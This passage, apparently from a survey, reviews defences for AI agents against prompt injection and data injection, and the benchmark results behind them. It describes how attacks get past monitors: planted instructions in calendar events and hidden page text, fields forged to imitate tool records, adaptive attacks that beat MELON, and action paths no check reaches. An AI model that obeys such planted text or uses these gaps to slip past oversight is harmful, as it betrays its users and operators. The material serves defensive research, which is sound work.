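| Gemma, τ = 0 | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma, set to avoid false alarms | 0% | 37.5% |

Ahad and colleagues designed these cases to isolate the problem, so the rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work. CausalArmor also responds to a flag by cleaning, not blocking. If the cleaning model keeps Alice's account number, the payment goes ahead after a short delay. But like the other filters that target instructions, the cleaning model would probably keep a false account number too. CausalArmor can therefore flag a falsified invoice without doing anything about it.

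A model that reads the influential text and applies explicit rules can better separate authorised actions from unauthorised ones, though not always. AgentWatcher, one such monitor, flagged 21 of the 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of the 24 authorised ones when the outside text agreed with the user's request. When the outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48. An attacker might exploit this to block legitimate payments, although Ahad and colleagues did not test that.

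### Comparing an action with what the agent expected to do

In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), each time the agent acts, it names one to three tools it may use next. If its next proposal uses a different tool, the monitor retrieves the five passages most relevant to the proposal. To score a passage, the monitor measures how much removing it lowers the log-probability of the proposed tool, divided by the length of the tool's name. It then subtracts the same measure for the most likely of the named tools. Suppose that removing a passage lowers the length-adjusted log-probability of sending money, the proposed action, by 2 and raises that of reading a file, the expected action, by 1. The passage scores 2 − (−1) = 3 because it made the payment more likely and the expected action less likely.

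An expected tool can still receive a dangerous argument, such as the wrong recipient. To catch this, ActGuard searches earlier tool outputs for the text of the arguments and retrieves the passages they came from. A separate model reads these along with neighbouring passages and masks only those it confirms as malicious. Tracing arguments was the most important part of the system. In one group of tasks, attacks succeeded 3% of the time with the full system and 24.5% of the time without this step.

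The agent's predictions don't need to be perfect because a wrong one only triggers a closer check. Without attacks, predictions of the next tools were right in 59% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. A complete plan made at the start matched what happened in only 10% to 16% of cases without attacks, and in none under attack.

The researchers ran ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks than AgentDojo's, some of which require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 51.1% to 2.1%, and the agent completed 48.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack success rate fell from 5.4% to zero, but task completion fell from 70% to 60%. The time per task roughly doubled, from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds. ActGuard may therefore be less worthwhile for models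 that already resist most attacks.

### SIEVE and the three verdicts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, do use a plan made at the start, but they allow the agent to depart from it. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the user's request into an intent graph. The graph lists the tool calls the task should need and the order they depend on. For each argument, it also specifies one of three origins:

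- a fixed value from the user's request, such as an amount of $50;
- a named field in an earlier tool's output, such as the temperature in a weather report;
- an earlier output as a whole, when nobody can know in advance where in it the value will be.

When the agent proposes an action, ordinary program code compares it with the graph and returns one of three verdicts. "Pass" means that the action matches exactly one expected call and every argument has the expected value. The agent may then go ahead without another model call. "Deviation" means that the call doesn't fit the graph or an argument has the wrong value. "Unresolved" means that the code can't tell, for instance because an account number comes from somewhere in a free-text letter. SIEVE escalates deviations and unresolved cases to a second layer, which calculates

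score = 0.1·relevance + 0.7·necessity + 0.1·source + 0.1·(1 − risk).

Relevance is the similarity between the user's request and the agent's reason for the action. A language model rates how necessary the action is for the task. The source term is a reliability rating, which stayed fixed in the tests. Each tool has a preset risk. The system approves actions that score 0.8 or more, blocks those that score 0.5 or less, and asks the user about the rest.

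SIEVE's weights give the stakes little influence over whether an action is approved. If relevance and source both score 0.8, SIEVE approves reading a file (risk 0.1) when necessity is at least 0.79, and transferring money (risk 1.0) when necessity is at least 0.91. Following the value-of-information calculation would make the requirement depend on the amount of the transfer, which isn't possible with a fixed risk for each tool.

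Liang and colleagues compared SIEVE with a version that sent every monitored action to the second layer for an audit. SIEVE made 43.1% fewer calls to that layer, 2.05 per task instead of 3.60, and the agent completed 97.5% of clean tasks either way. The time per task fell from 2.74 to 2.07 seconds. Skipping audits saved about 1,100 tokens, but total token use fell by only 11.5% because both versions also used about 2,700 tokens to write a graph. An auditor that didn't need a graph might use no more tokens than SIEVE.

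With SIEVE, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.34% of the time. On AgentLure, a benchmark whose attacks imitate normal parts of the task, the rate fell from 33.1% to 5.94%. It rose to 7.5% when another model, given the scoring rules and what SIEVE had recorded about the original attack, rewrote each attack once. An attacker who could keep trying would probably succeed more often.

The first layer has a weakness that these tests don't measure. It checks that the agent took a value from the field named in the graph, but not that the value is correct. If an attacker changes the account number in that database field, the verdict is still "pass" and no model checks the payment.

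### Content the user asked the agent to follow

Nineteen of the 320 AgentLure attacks on SIEVE succeeded. Seventeen of those 19 involved handoffs, skills or workflows, which agents are supposed to follow. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". An attacker had replaced the event's description with an instruction to give an outsider edit access to a budget file. The agent did so with the approval of SIEVE's second layer.

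The usual signs of an attack were missing. The instruction was in the event the user had named, and following it was what the user had asked for. Most importantly, the attacker had replaced the original action item instead of adding to it, so nothing in the agent's context contradicted the false one. A real event could have had the same wording. The monitor had no trusted reference to compare the event with, and it could not have obtained one by reasoning more about the same text.

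Asking the user may not help either, because a user who has the agent read an event may not know what the event should contain. Liang and colleagues conclude that the system needs outside evidence, such as an authenticated version of the event. As an easier precaution, the user could limit in advance what the agent may do, for example by letting it follow the event's action item but not share files outside the company. SIEVE could then block such sharing without knowing what the event originally contained.

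### Tracking where data came from

Another approach is to design the system so that most inputs can't affect a consequential action, which leaves less to check. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that CaMeL and FIDES adapt information-flow control, an established method in computer security, to agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. Before a consequential action, ordinary code checks the labels, so no language model has to recognise an attack.

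If a normal agent followed this rule, reading one web page would make its whole context untrusted and rule out most consequential actions from then on. FIDES therefore stores untrusted outputs in variables. The planning model gets a name such as "result 7" and can pass it to a tool without reading the content. A separate model with no tools can read the content and return an answer in a fixed format. FIDES also lets the planning model open a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, whereas in CaMeL the plan can't depend on tool outputs.

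Other labels record who may read each piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Cy may read one file, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cy may receive a summary of both. So the agent in the sales-report example could still email the team after reading an untrusted forum thread, if everyone on the team may read the data it used. These labels prevent leaks, but they don't stop a planted instruction from making the agent include a false explanation in the email.

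With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but the guarantee depends on correct labels and rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs of this kind also complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks. Part of the drop comes from tasks whose next step depends on a document's contents, such as working through a to-do list.

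An agent can still complete some of these tasks if a person approves the blocked actions. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, which tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can avoid unnecessary violations. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so a to-do list of ten items takes one decision instead of ten. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. People might consider each request more carefully if there are fewer of them, since Anthropic's testers rarely refused dangerous commands after seeing many harmless ones. But each decision also covers more, and a user who vouches for the list without reading it also approves any item an attacker has added. The researchers counted decisions in runs without attacks and assumed that the person would approve, so their results don't show how carefully people would decide.

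Labels have an advantage over cleaning because they apply equally to planted instructions and false data. An account number from an untrusted invoice stays labeled untrusted whether or not it is correct, so a rule that requires a trusted recipient blocks the payment, but someone still has to find out whether the number is correct.

The labels may also miss indirect influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well systems detect that an outside source has influenced an action, using 400 scenarios made for the test. FIDES had an F1 score of 0.522, where 1 is perfect. NeuroTaint, the paper's own method, scored 0.928 by also looking for delayed influence and for text that affects which action the agent chooses. NeuroTaint analyses a run after it has finished, so it can't stop the action.

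### Giving the agent fewer tools

Least privilege, the rule of granting only the access a task needs, is another way to reduce what needs checking. An agent without access to a payment tool can't make a payment, whatever it reads. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule at every step. Before deployment, the system tests the agent's tools to find out what they actually do and sorts them into low and high risk. By default, read-only tools are low risk and tools that change something are high risk.

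At each step, the agent proposes the tools it wants to use. If all are low risk, it can use any low-risk tool. If all are high risk, it can use only the ones it proposed, and a language model must approve each call. If the proposal mixes the two, the agent gets the low-risk tools and must ask again for the others. The approving model sees only a short summary of the task's progress, which protects it from most of the planted text. But the model that writes the summary reads tool outputs, so a planted claim could reach the approving model through the summary.

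On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM had a low attack success rate, and the agent completed more tasks than it did unprotected, whether or not it was under attack. Betser and colleagues suggest that working in short steps with fewer tools helps the agent. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run. Betser and colleagues took the results for rival systems from those systems' own papers, so comparisons with them are rough.

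Wang and colleagues ran several such designs under the same conditions while testing ActGuard. Progent restricts tools with permission rules, and DRIFT makes a plan with rules and checks departures from it. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The figures for completed tasks are from runs without an attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn | Attack success, AgentDyn |
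|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 33.9% | 46.7% | 51.1% |
| CaMeL | 24.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 60.8% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| DRIFT | 62.9% | 1.9% | 18.3% | 3.6% |
| ActGuard | 68.0% | 0.4% | 48.3% | 2.1% |

On AgentDyn, where an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do next, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. It would probably have done better with a larger, newer model than GPT-4o-mini, because it requires the model to write a working program. Costa and colleagues found that a stronger model made better use of FIDES. With its rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1.

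These designs suit routine work whose steps an operator can list in advance, such as paying approved suppliers. For open-ended work, an operator could combine them with checks on actions. The agent would have no access to the most dangerous tools, and the monitor would examine what led it to use the others.

### Influence spread over several inputs

Leave-one-out scoring works best when a single input is responsible for the action. If the same planted instruction appears in both the log and the forum thread, removing either leaves the other in place, so the action remains almost as likely and both scores may be close to zero. An attacker could also spread the influence across several texts so that none of them outweighs the user's request.

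Kim and colleagues argue that spreading influence evenly across passages is difficult in practice, because one passage eventually has to turn the preparation into a command. CausalArmor did stop the multi-step attacks in AgentDojo. But those attacks weren't designed to spread influence evenly, so the results are weak evidence that it would stop attacks that were.

Scoring groups of inputs would help, but even 20 tool outputs form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. ActGuard handles the simplest case by merging nearly identical passages before it scores them. When researchers inserted the same attack many times, its success rate did not rise, but the agent completed fewer tasks because it spent so many attempts on repairs. Merging wouldn't catch different texts that each contribute part of the influence.

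### Harm without a flagged action

CausalArmor saves time by scoring only the actions on its privileged list, but this leaves some harmful results unchecked. A web page might lead the agent to tell the user that an unreliable supplier is reliable. Writing a summary isn't a privileged action, so it isn't scored. The user may then sign a contract with that supplier, and no monitor watches the user's decision. In the sales-report example, a false note in the database might lead the second agent to report that the figures are complete. That agent changes nothing itself, so a monitor on it has no consequential action to examine.

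Costa and colleagues point out that a tool that only reads could still reveal private information through its searches of the public web, because others may be able to see them. A false note saved to memory can also influence a payment weeks later. An operator can add web requests and saving to memory to the list of privileged actions, but this means more checks.

CausalArmor's test would not work if summaries were added to the list. A good summary depends mostly on the document and only slightly on the request to summarise it, so the monitor would flag nearly every good summary. The cleaning would also leave any false statements in place.

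## Active tests that make tampering visible

CausalArmor removes a tool output to see whether the agent would still take the same action. This is an active test because the monitor changes something and observes the response, instead of only reading what it receives. Such tests can expose a forged input that looks perfect, because it may not respond to the change as a genuine one would.

### A secret signal in a machine's controls

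In 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment facility. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes how the worm recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds before each attack, then replayed them in a loop while the centrifuges spun fast enough to tear themselves apart. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares such replay attacks to intruders recording security video and playing it back during a break-in.

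The replayed readings were genuine but old, so checking whether they looked plausible would have found nothing wrong. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to the commands that control a machine. The machine responds to the signal, so live readings contain a trace of it, while a recording contains only traces of earlier signals.

Suppose a controller keeps a tank at a set temperature, and the readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Before each command, the controller tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract half a degree, a change that affects only the next reading. The monitor takes each reading's difference from the set temperature, reverses the sign if the controller subtracted, and averages the results. The average should be about 0.5 for live readings and 0 for a recording. With 100 readings and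 a threshold of 0.25, the monitor mistakes one for the other about 1% of the time.

The signal makes control less accurate. In this example, it raises the average squared error of the temperature from 1 to 1.25. Halving the signal would cut the increase to a quarter, but the monitor would need 400 readings. The method in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) gives up some control performance to get the best chance of detection. The monitor also has to know how the machine normally responds. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that learns this and adjusts the signal during operation.

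Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive detection can fail against attackers who know how a system behaves and can access some of its inputs and outputs. A watermark helps only while it stays secret, because an attacker who can read the commands can add the expected response to the false readings.

In tests for language models, the monitor changes what a model receives and watches what the model does, because a web page doesn't respond to an agent's commands the way a centrifuge does.

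### A secret the model has to repeat

In known-answer detection, the software generates a random key and tells a separate model to repeat it and ignore the suspect text that follows. If the key is missing from the model's answer, the text has probably diverted the model.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, improved the test by training the separate model to be easier to divert. The training minimises

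β·ℓ(clean text) − ℓ(attacked text),

where ℓ measures how far the model is from repeating the key and β sets the weight of the first term. The model learns to repeat the key beside clean text and to fail beside attacked text. Over three rounds, the researchers alternated this training with a program that rewrote the attacks to evade the current detector while still misleading the model that does the user's task.

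In a test on 35,700 attacked texts, DataSentinel missed at most 7% in any group. It wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts. Without the special training, known-answer detection missed up to 21% of attacked texts and wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean ones. A check took 1.6 seconds, about a tenth of the time the main model needed for its task.

When adaptive attackers knew everything except the key, DataSentinel missed at most 6% of their attacks in all but one case. It missed 87% when the user wanted to know whether a text was positive or negative and the attacker wanted the same judgment of a different text. In that case, the attacker needed no new instruction, only data that changed the answer.

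DataSentinel has done much worse on agents. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reduced the average attack success rate only from 16.9% to 14.0%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 51.1%. In the LongPIBench tests, it flagged every harmless research paper. It was trained on 500 short news texts, which may explain why it performs poorly on long documents and tool outputs.

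### Rerunning the agent without the user's request

If a planted instruction has taken over an agent, the agent's next action no longer depends much on the user's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by running the agent a second time with the request replaced by one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs lead to a similar tool call, MELON stops the agent before it makes the call.

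Suppose the forum thread in the sales-report example contains an instruction to email a password file to an outsider. In the second run, the agent has no sales report to send but still proposes emailing the password file, so that call matches the one in the first run. The email to the team about the report has no match in the second run, because neither the log nor the thread contains an instruction to send it.

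The second run often proposes the attacker's action earlier because it has no other work to do first. MELON therefore keeps all the calls from the second run and compares each new call with the whole list. It ignores the accompanying text, which can differ even when the actions are the same. This was the most important design choice. Comparing the text as well raised the success rate of the strongest attack from 0.95% to 17.33%.

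With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It roughly doubled the number of model calls, although the two runs can happen in parallel. The agent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80.4% without a defence. MELON raised false alarms on nine tasks, and in all nine the user had told the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues count these as real risks rather than errors, but the user's request still isn't completed.

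In 48 of the 66 successful attacks examined, the attacker needed the agent only to write text, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 10, the original run reused information it already had, while the second run called a tool to fetch it again.

Zhu and colleagues also propose using n different replacement requests and averaging the results. If the average similarity is μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of an error is at most

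e^(−2n(θ − μ)²).

With 100 requests and a gap of 0.2 between θ and μ, the limit is about 0.03%. But the formula assumes that the runs err independently, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same text each time. Reaching that limit would also take 100 extra runs at every step.

Adaptive attackers have beaten MELON. He et al. gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 82% of the cases, and in 90% with 500 attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* also reports adaptive attacks that defeated both MELON and DataSentinel.

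### Keeping the request and weakening the content

AttriGuard keeps the user's request in the second run and weakens the outside content instead. A language model rewrites each tool output so that it keeps the facts but is less able to direct the agent. The model first turns structures that look like code into ordinary sentences, then turns commands into descriptions, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. An optional third step weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.

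The quantity that He and colleagues want to measure is

control effect = log P(call | original content) − log P(call | weakened content).

This resembles CausalArmor's leave-one-out score, except that AttriGuard weakens all the tool outputs at once. Because these probabilities are often unavailable, AttriGuard reruns the agent and checks whether it proposes the call again. A call with the same tool and arguments passes. If only the arguments differ, another model checks whether the call still fits the user's request. A call that fails returns an empty result and a warning, and the agent continues its task.

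The second run copies the agent's earlier actions exactly and makes a new choice only for the current step. Otherwise small, harmless differences between the runs would add up until the calls no longer matched.

The table shows results with GPT-4.1-mini against one of the stronger fixed attacks.

| What the rewriting changes | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 76.5% | 12.2% |
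| Structure and commands | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Structure, commands and reasons | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| Structure and commands, with no original content for the agent | 61.8% | 0.0% |

The last row shows why AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the test. An agent that works from it directly can lose details it needs. (The completion rates are consistent with a set of only 34 tasks, so the rows differ by just a few tasks.)

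Across four models and four fixed attacks on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was zero or close to it. The tests by He and colleagues excluded attacks that needed only text and tasks in which the user handed a decision over to outside content, and therefore did not cover MELON's most common failure. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard increased the agent's running time from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds. With Llama 3.3 70B, the agent used about twice as many tokens, not counting those used by the rewriting model.

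The adaptive attacker that defeated MELON in 82% of cases defeated AttriGuard in 6.6%, and raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't help the attacker. The 6.6% represents only 4 cases out of 61, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%. In all four successful attacks, the goal was to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker removed every trace of a command and left a hint that the site had more information. An agent looking for information might follow such a hint anyway, so the call to visit the site passed the test.

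### Finding the step at which control was lost

A planted instruction can stay in the context for several steps before the agent acts on it. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs a test each time a tool returns something, to find the step at which the outside content starts to control the agent's actions.

AgentSentry first replaces the user's request with a question about whether the content is trying to control the agent. The model has to quote the passages responsible and name the action they call for. The software deletes those passages and runs the agent again, once with the user's request and once with the question. No action in these runs takes effect. The main score is

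S = P(action | request, original content) − P(action | request, cleaned content).

With one run for each condition, S is 1 if the proposed action disappears after the cleaning and 0 if it remains. AgentSentry raises an alarm when S is 1 and the action named in answer to the question also disappears. It also raises an alarm if the outside content's influence grows over three successive tool results, or if the agent later proposes a harmful action that an earlier test had traced to the content.

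In one test, a user asked the agent to schedule a lunch. A calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to an outsider and delete the evidence. The question exposed the instruction after the first two tool results, but the agent was still looking up a contact and creating the lunch event. It proposed both actions even with the instruction removed, so AgentSentry allowed them. After the third result, the agent proposed to read the email. It didn't propose this with the instruction removed, so AgentSentry blocked the action, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch using the cleaned content.

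The table shows the researchers' comparison on AgentDojo, using Qwen3-Max as the agent. The second column gives the share of ordinary tasks in which the defence intervened even though there was no attack.

| Defence | False interventions | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 85.6% | 57.7% | 33.2% |
| CausalArmor | 66.0% | 69.1% | 53.4% | 12.0% |
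| MELON | 14.4% | 74.2% | 41.1% | 1.7% |
| AttriGuard | 23.7% | 76.3% | 74.9% | 7.3% |
| AgentSentry | 4.1% | 80.4% | 82.5% | 0.0% |

AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each of three models, which puts the success rate of attacks like these below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. The results for its rivals are less certain, because CausalArmor and AttriGuard each report that almost no attacks succeeded against their own systems on the same benchmark. Differences in models, attacks and settings could explain much of the gap between the two sets of results.

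Much of AgentSentry's advantage in completed tasks comes from allowing the agent to continue after an alarm. On office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92.3% with the full system and 55.4% when every alarm ended the task. No attack succeeded in either version.

Longer tasks were harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks in which the planted content had to pass through 3 to 24 intermediate items, through the agent's memory, or through several sources before it took effect. Eleven succeeded against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. MELON let 32 through, but it stopped the rest by blocking the email the user had asked for, so it completed none of the tasks.

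The researchers also designed 36 attacks to exploit particular parts of AgentSentry. Nineteen of them worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. With so few cases, the true success rate of such attacks against AgentSentry could be anywhere from 1% to 33%. In both attacks that got past AgentSentry, the attacker had presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact.

### False data and a second source

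These tests look for text that controls the agent, so a false recipient gets through. Suppose someone changes the account number on an invoice, and a user then asks the agent to pay it. In MELON's second run, nobody has asked for a payment, so there is probably no matching call. AttriGuard's rewriting keeps the account number, so the payment still goes through. AgentSentry finds no command to quote, so it deletes nothing.

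The agent can still detect the change by getting the account number from another source. This is also an active test, because the agent requests information that the attacker may not have been able to prepare. But the second source has to be independent of the first, meaning that whatever made one wrong is unlikely to have made the other wrong in the same way. Calling the supplier on a phone number printed on the invoice wouldn't help, because the attacker could have changed that too. Calling a number from last year's signed contract would be better.

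Dependence between sources is often harder to see. A company database may match the invoice because a clerk copied the account number from the invoice. Two websites may have taken the same false figure from a third, and two agents may agree because both read the same file.

Suppose one account number in 1,000 is false, and a second source confirms every correct number but only 1% of false ones. If the two sources agree, the chance that the number is false falls to about one in 100,000. But if the attacker controls both sources in half of all attacks, the chance falls only to about one in 2,000. Ten more websites that copy either source wouldn't reduce it further.

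An operator can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance where the agent must look up each kind of fact. If the agent finds its second source through a link in the first, the attacker may have chosen both. The operator also needs a rule for when sources disagree, since the agent can tell that at least one is wrong but not which. The supplier may really have changed banks, making the old contract out of date, so the agent should hold the payment until someone can confirm the change.

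### When a test repays its cost

An active test uses time and tokens on every task, including harmless ones. Adding AgentSentry to an agent running Qwen3-Max raised the time for an ordinary AgentDojo task from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds and multiplied token use by 2.5. The agent's task completion rate also fell by about 5 percentage points.

Suppose the tokens for an ordinary task cost 10 cents and a completed task is worth $2. The test then costs 15 cents in extra tokens and about 10 cents in failed tasks, or about 25 cents in all. If one task in 1,000 is attacked, a third of attacks would succeed without the test, and the test stops every attack, then the test pays for itself when a successful attack does more than about $750 of damage.

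The threshold is much higher for models that already resist most attacks. At the 0.09% success rate that Trajectory Labs measured for the latest Claude models, the damage would have to exceed about $280,000. An adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often, which would lower the threshold.

An operator can run fewer tests by testing only before consequential actions, as CausalArmor does, but a single test can't show how the content's influence grew over earlier steps. Some of the attacks on long tasks made the agent collect data that the user hadn't asked for and include it in an email to the correct recipient. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the part of AgentSentry that tracks influence over several steps, 43 of 48 of these attacks succeeded, up from 7.

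## How attackers use inputs that nobody checks

An attacker who finds an input or action that no check examines can use it without having to fool a check. The deceptive player in the grid game won in a similar way, by moving in a direction the defender rarely measured. These gaps have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

### File edits and hidden effects

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier doesn't examine edits to files inside the project. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this leaves unchecked. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on servers and software releases. Each made the user's goal clear but didn't specify exactly what the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct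 one.

Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. The classifier examined 160 of the 253 actions and skipped the other 93, which were file edits. Among the actions it examined, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. These rates imply that about 36% of the unauthorised actions were file edits, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, on tasks that involved cleaning up leftovers from earlier work. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often edited a state file instead, where a program records what exists.

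The 81.0% is much higher than the 17% that Anthropic measured, but Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their figure doesn't describe ordinary use. Their tests involved no attacker, but a planted instruction could lead an agent to make the same kind of edit. An operator could reduce the gap by sending edits to the classifier only when other programs act on the file, as they do with settings and state files. This would add checks, and the classifier would still make mistakes.

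Checking a command may not be enough either, because the harm can be in a program that the command starts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that users had asked for and auto mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced the project's source code with a comment. The other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables.

The paper proposes running each command first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and giving the approving model a report of what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command without reading the program. On the benchmark SABER, the median approval took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. But a sandbox can't show what happens after an email leaves the system, and a program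 may behave differently in a copy.

### Which actions a check can reach

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. They compare how many of these a check can examine from different positions. A gateway, which inspects requests on their way to tool servers, examines only one path in its simplest form. The permission system in the agent's own software examines five. A check in the kernel, the part of the operating system that handles access to files and the network, could examine 13. Five paths escape every check outside the kernel:

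- file and network operations that the agent's software performs directly;
- requests that go through another program on the same machine;
- jobs that the agent gives to a scheduler to run later;
- background processes that continue after the approved command has finished;
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent.

Toyoda and colleagues based most of this on analysing the designs, but they also ran 15 test actions covering four of the paths. A script replayed the same actions each time, without a language model, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what actually happened. A gateway combined with the agent software's own permission system examined all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, examined seven of those eight and none of the tool calls.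 Running both would have left one action unexamined.

A kernel-level check has less information about each action because it records file names and network addresses, but not the content of a message or the tool call that caused the action. It therefore can't detect a payment to the wrong account. It also records what unrelated programs on the same machine are doing. Coverage is only an upper limit on protection, because a check can examine an action and still wrongly allow it.

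An operator can use the same method to find gaps before an attacker does. The operator has the agent's software perform a list of harmless test actions, then compares the monitor's log with a separate record of what happened. Any action missing from the log took a path that the monitor doesn't cover.

### Hidden page text, tool descriptions and memory

A browser displays only part of the web page a server sends, while an agent may receive all of it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and confirmed 15,387 on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in parts that browsers don't display, such as code comments and metadata, which describes the page to search engines and other programs. Styling hid many of the rest. A user who looked at these pages before sending an agent to them would usually have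 seen nothing wrong.

Whether an agent follows planted instructions depends partly on how its software prepares the page. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time when they received plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. Converting a page to plain text saves tokens but removes the evidence that a sentence came from a hidden comment.

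An agent's software can keep a web page's full structure or delete whatever a visitor couldn't see. Deleting it removes most injections hidden in the page without anyone having to recognise them. But it also removes useful metadata, such as a publication date, and leaves any instructions in the visible text.

Tool descriptions and stored memories create a similar gap. Both can enter the context without a tool call in the current task, so a monitor that examines only tool outputs misses them. The remedy for tool descriptions is to scan them before the model reads them, which Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can do.

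The operator has to choose when to check the agent's memory. If the agent uses a saved note in 200 tasks, checking the note before saving it takes one check instead of 200. But nobody knows at that point whether the note will affect a summary or a payment. One compromise is to check the note briefly when saving it, record where it came from, and check it again only before a consequential action that depends on it. Without that record, whoever checks the note later can't tell whether it came from the user or from a web page.

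### Data that imitates the tool's own record

When an agent reads an email, the tool returns a record with separate fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender, but whoever wrote the email controls the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that text in the body can imitate the layout of the record, so that the model mistakes part of it for a second email from a trusted colleague. Ordinary software wouldn't make this mistake because it follows exact rules about where a field ends, whereas a language model only estimates where it ends.

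Let I be the instructions, R the data that the tool itself supplies, U the text that outsiders can write, and A the attacker's addition to U. A planted instruction works if the model M behaves as though A belonged to the instructions:

M(I, R, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, R, U).

Data injection works if the model behaves as though A came from the tool:

M(I, R, U + A) ≈ M(I, R + A, U).

In the second case, the agent still does what the user asked, but with the attacker's data. Many defences work by detecting a change in the agent's task, but in this case the task stays the same.

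Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections of this kind to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2. The data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's planted instructions. Prompt Guard 2 detected about a third of the planted instructions and none of the data injections. AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 data injections. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of them. Similarly, the attacks that got past SIEVE succeeded because each action fitted the user's request.

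The table shows three defences that did better.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict data tracking | 0.0% | 36.5% |

Random codes take the least work. The software adds an unpredictable code to every field name and tells the model to trust only fields with that code. In simpler tests, where a model answered a question about one tool response, this reduced the attack success rate from 31–43% to at most 3%. Most attacks that still worked on the agent added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent then included in a total. The method also needs data with named fields, so it can't protect free text.

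The software can instead delete the punctuation that the imitation relies on. In the simpler tests, this also stopped nearly all the attacks, but accuracy on harmless records fell from 81–85% to 68–72% because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters.

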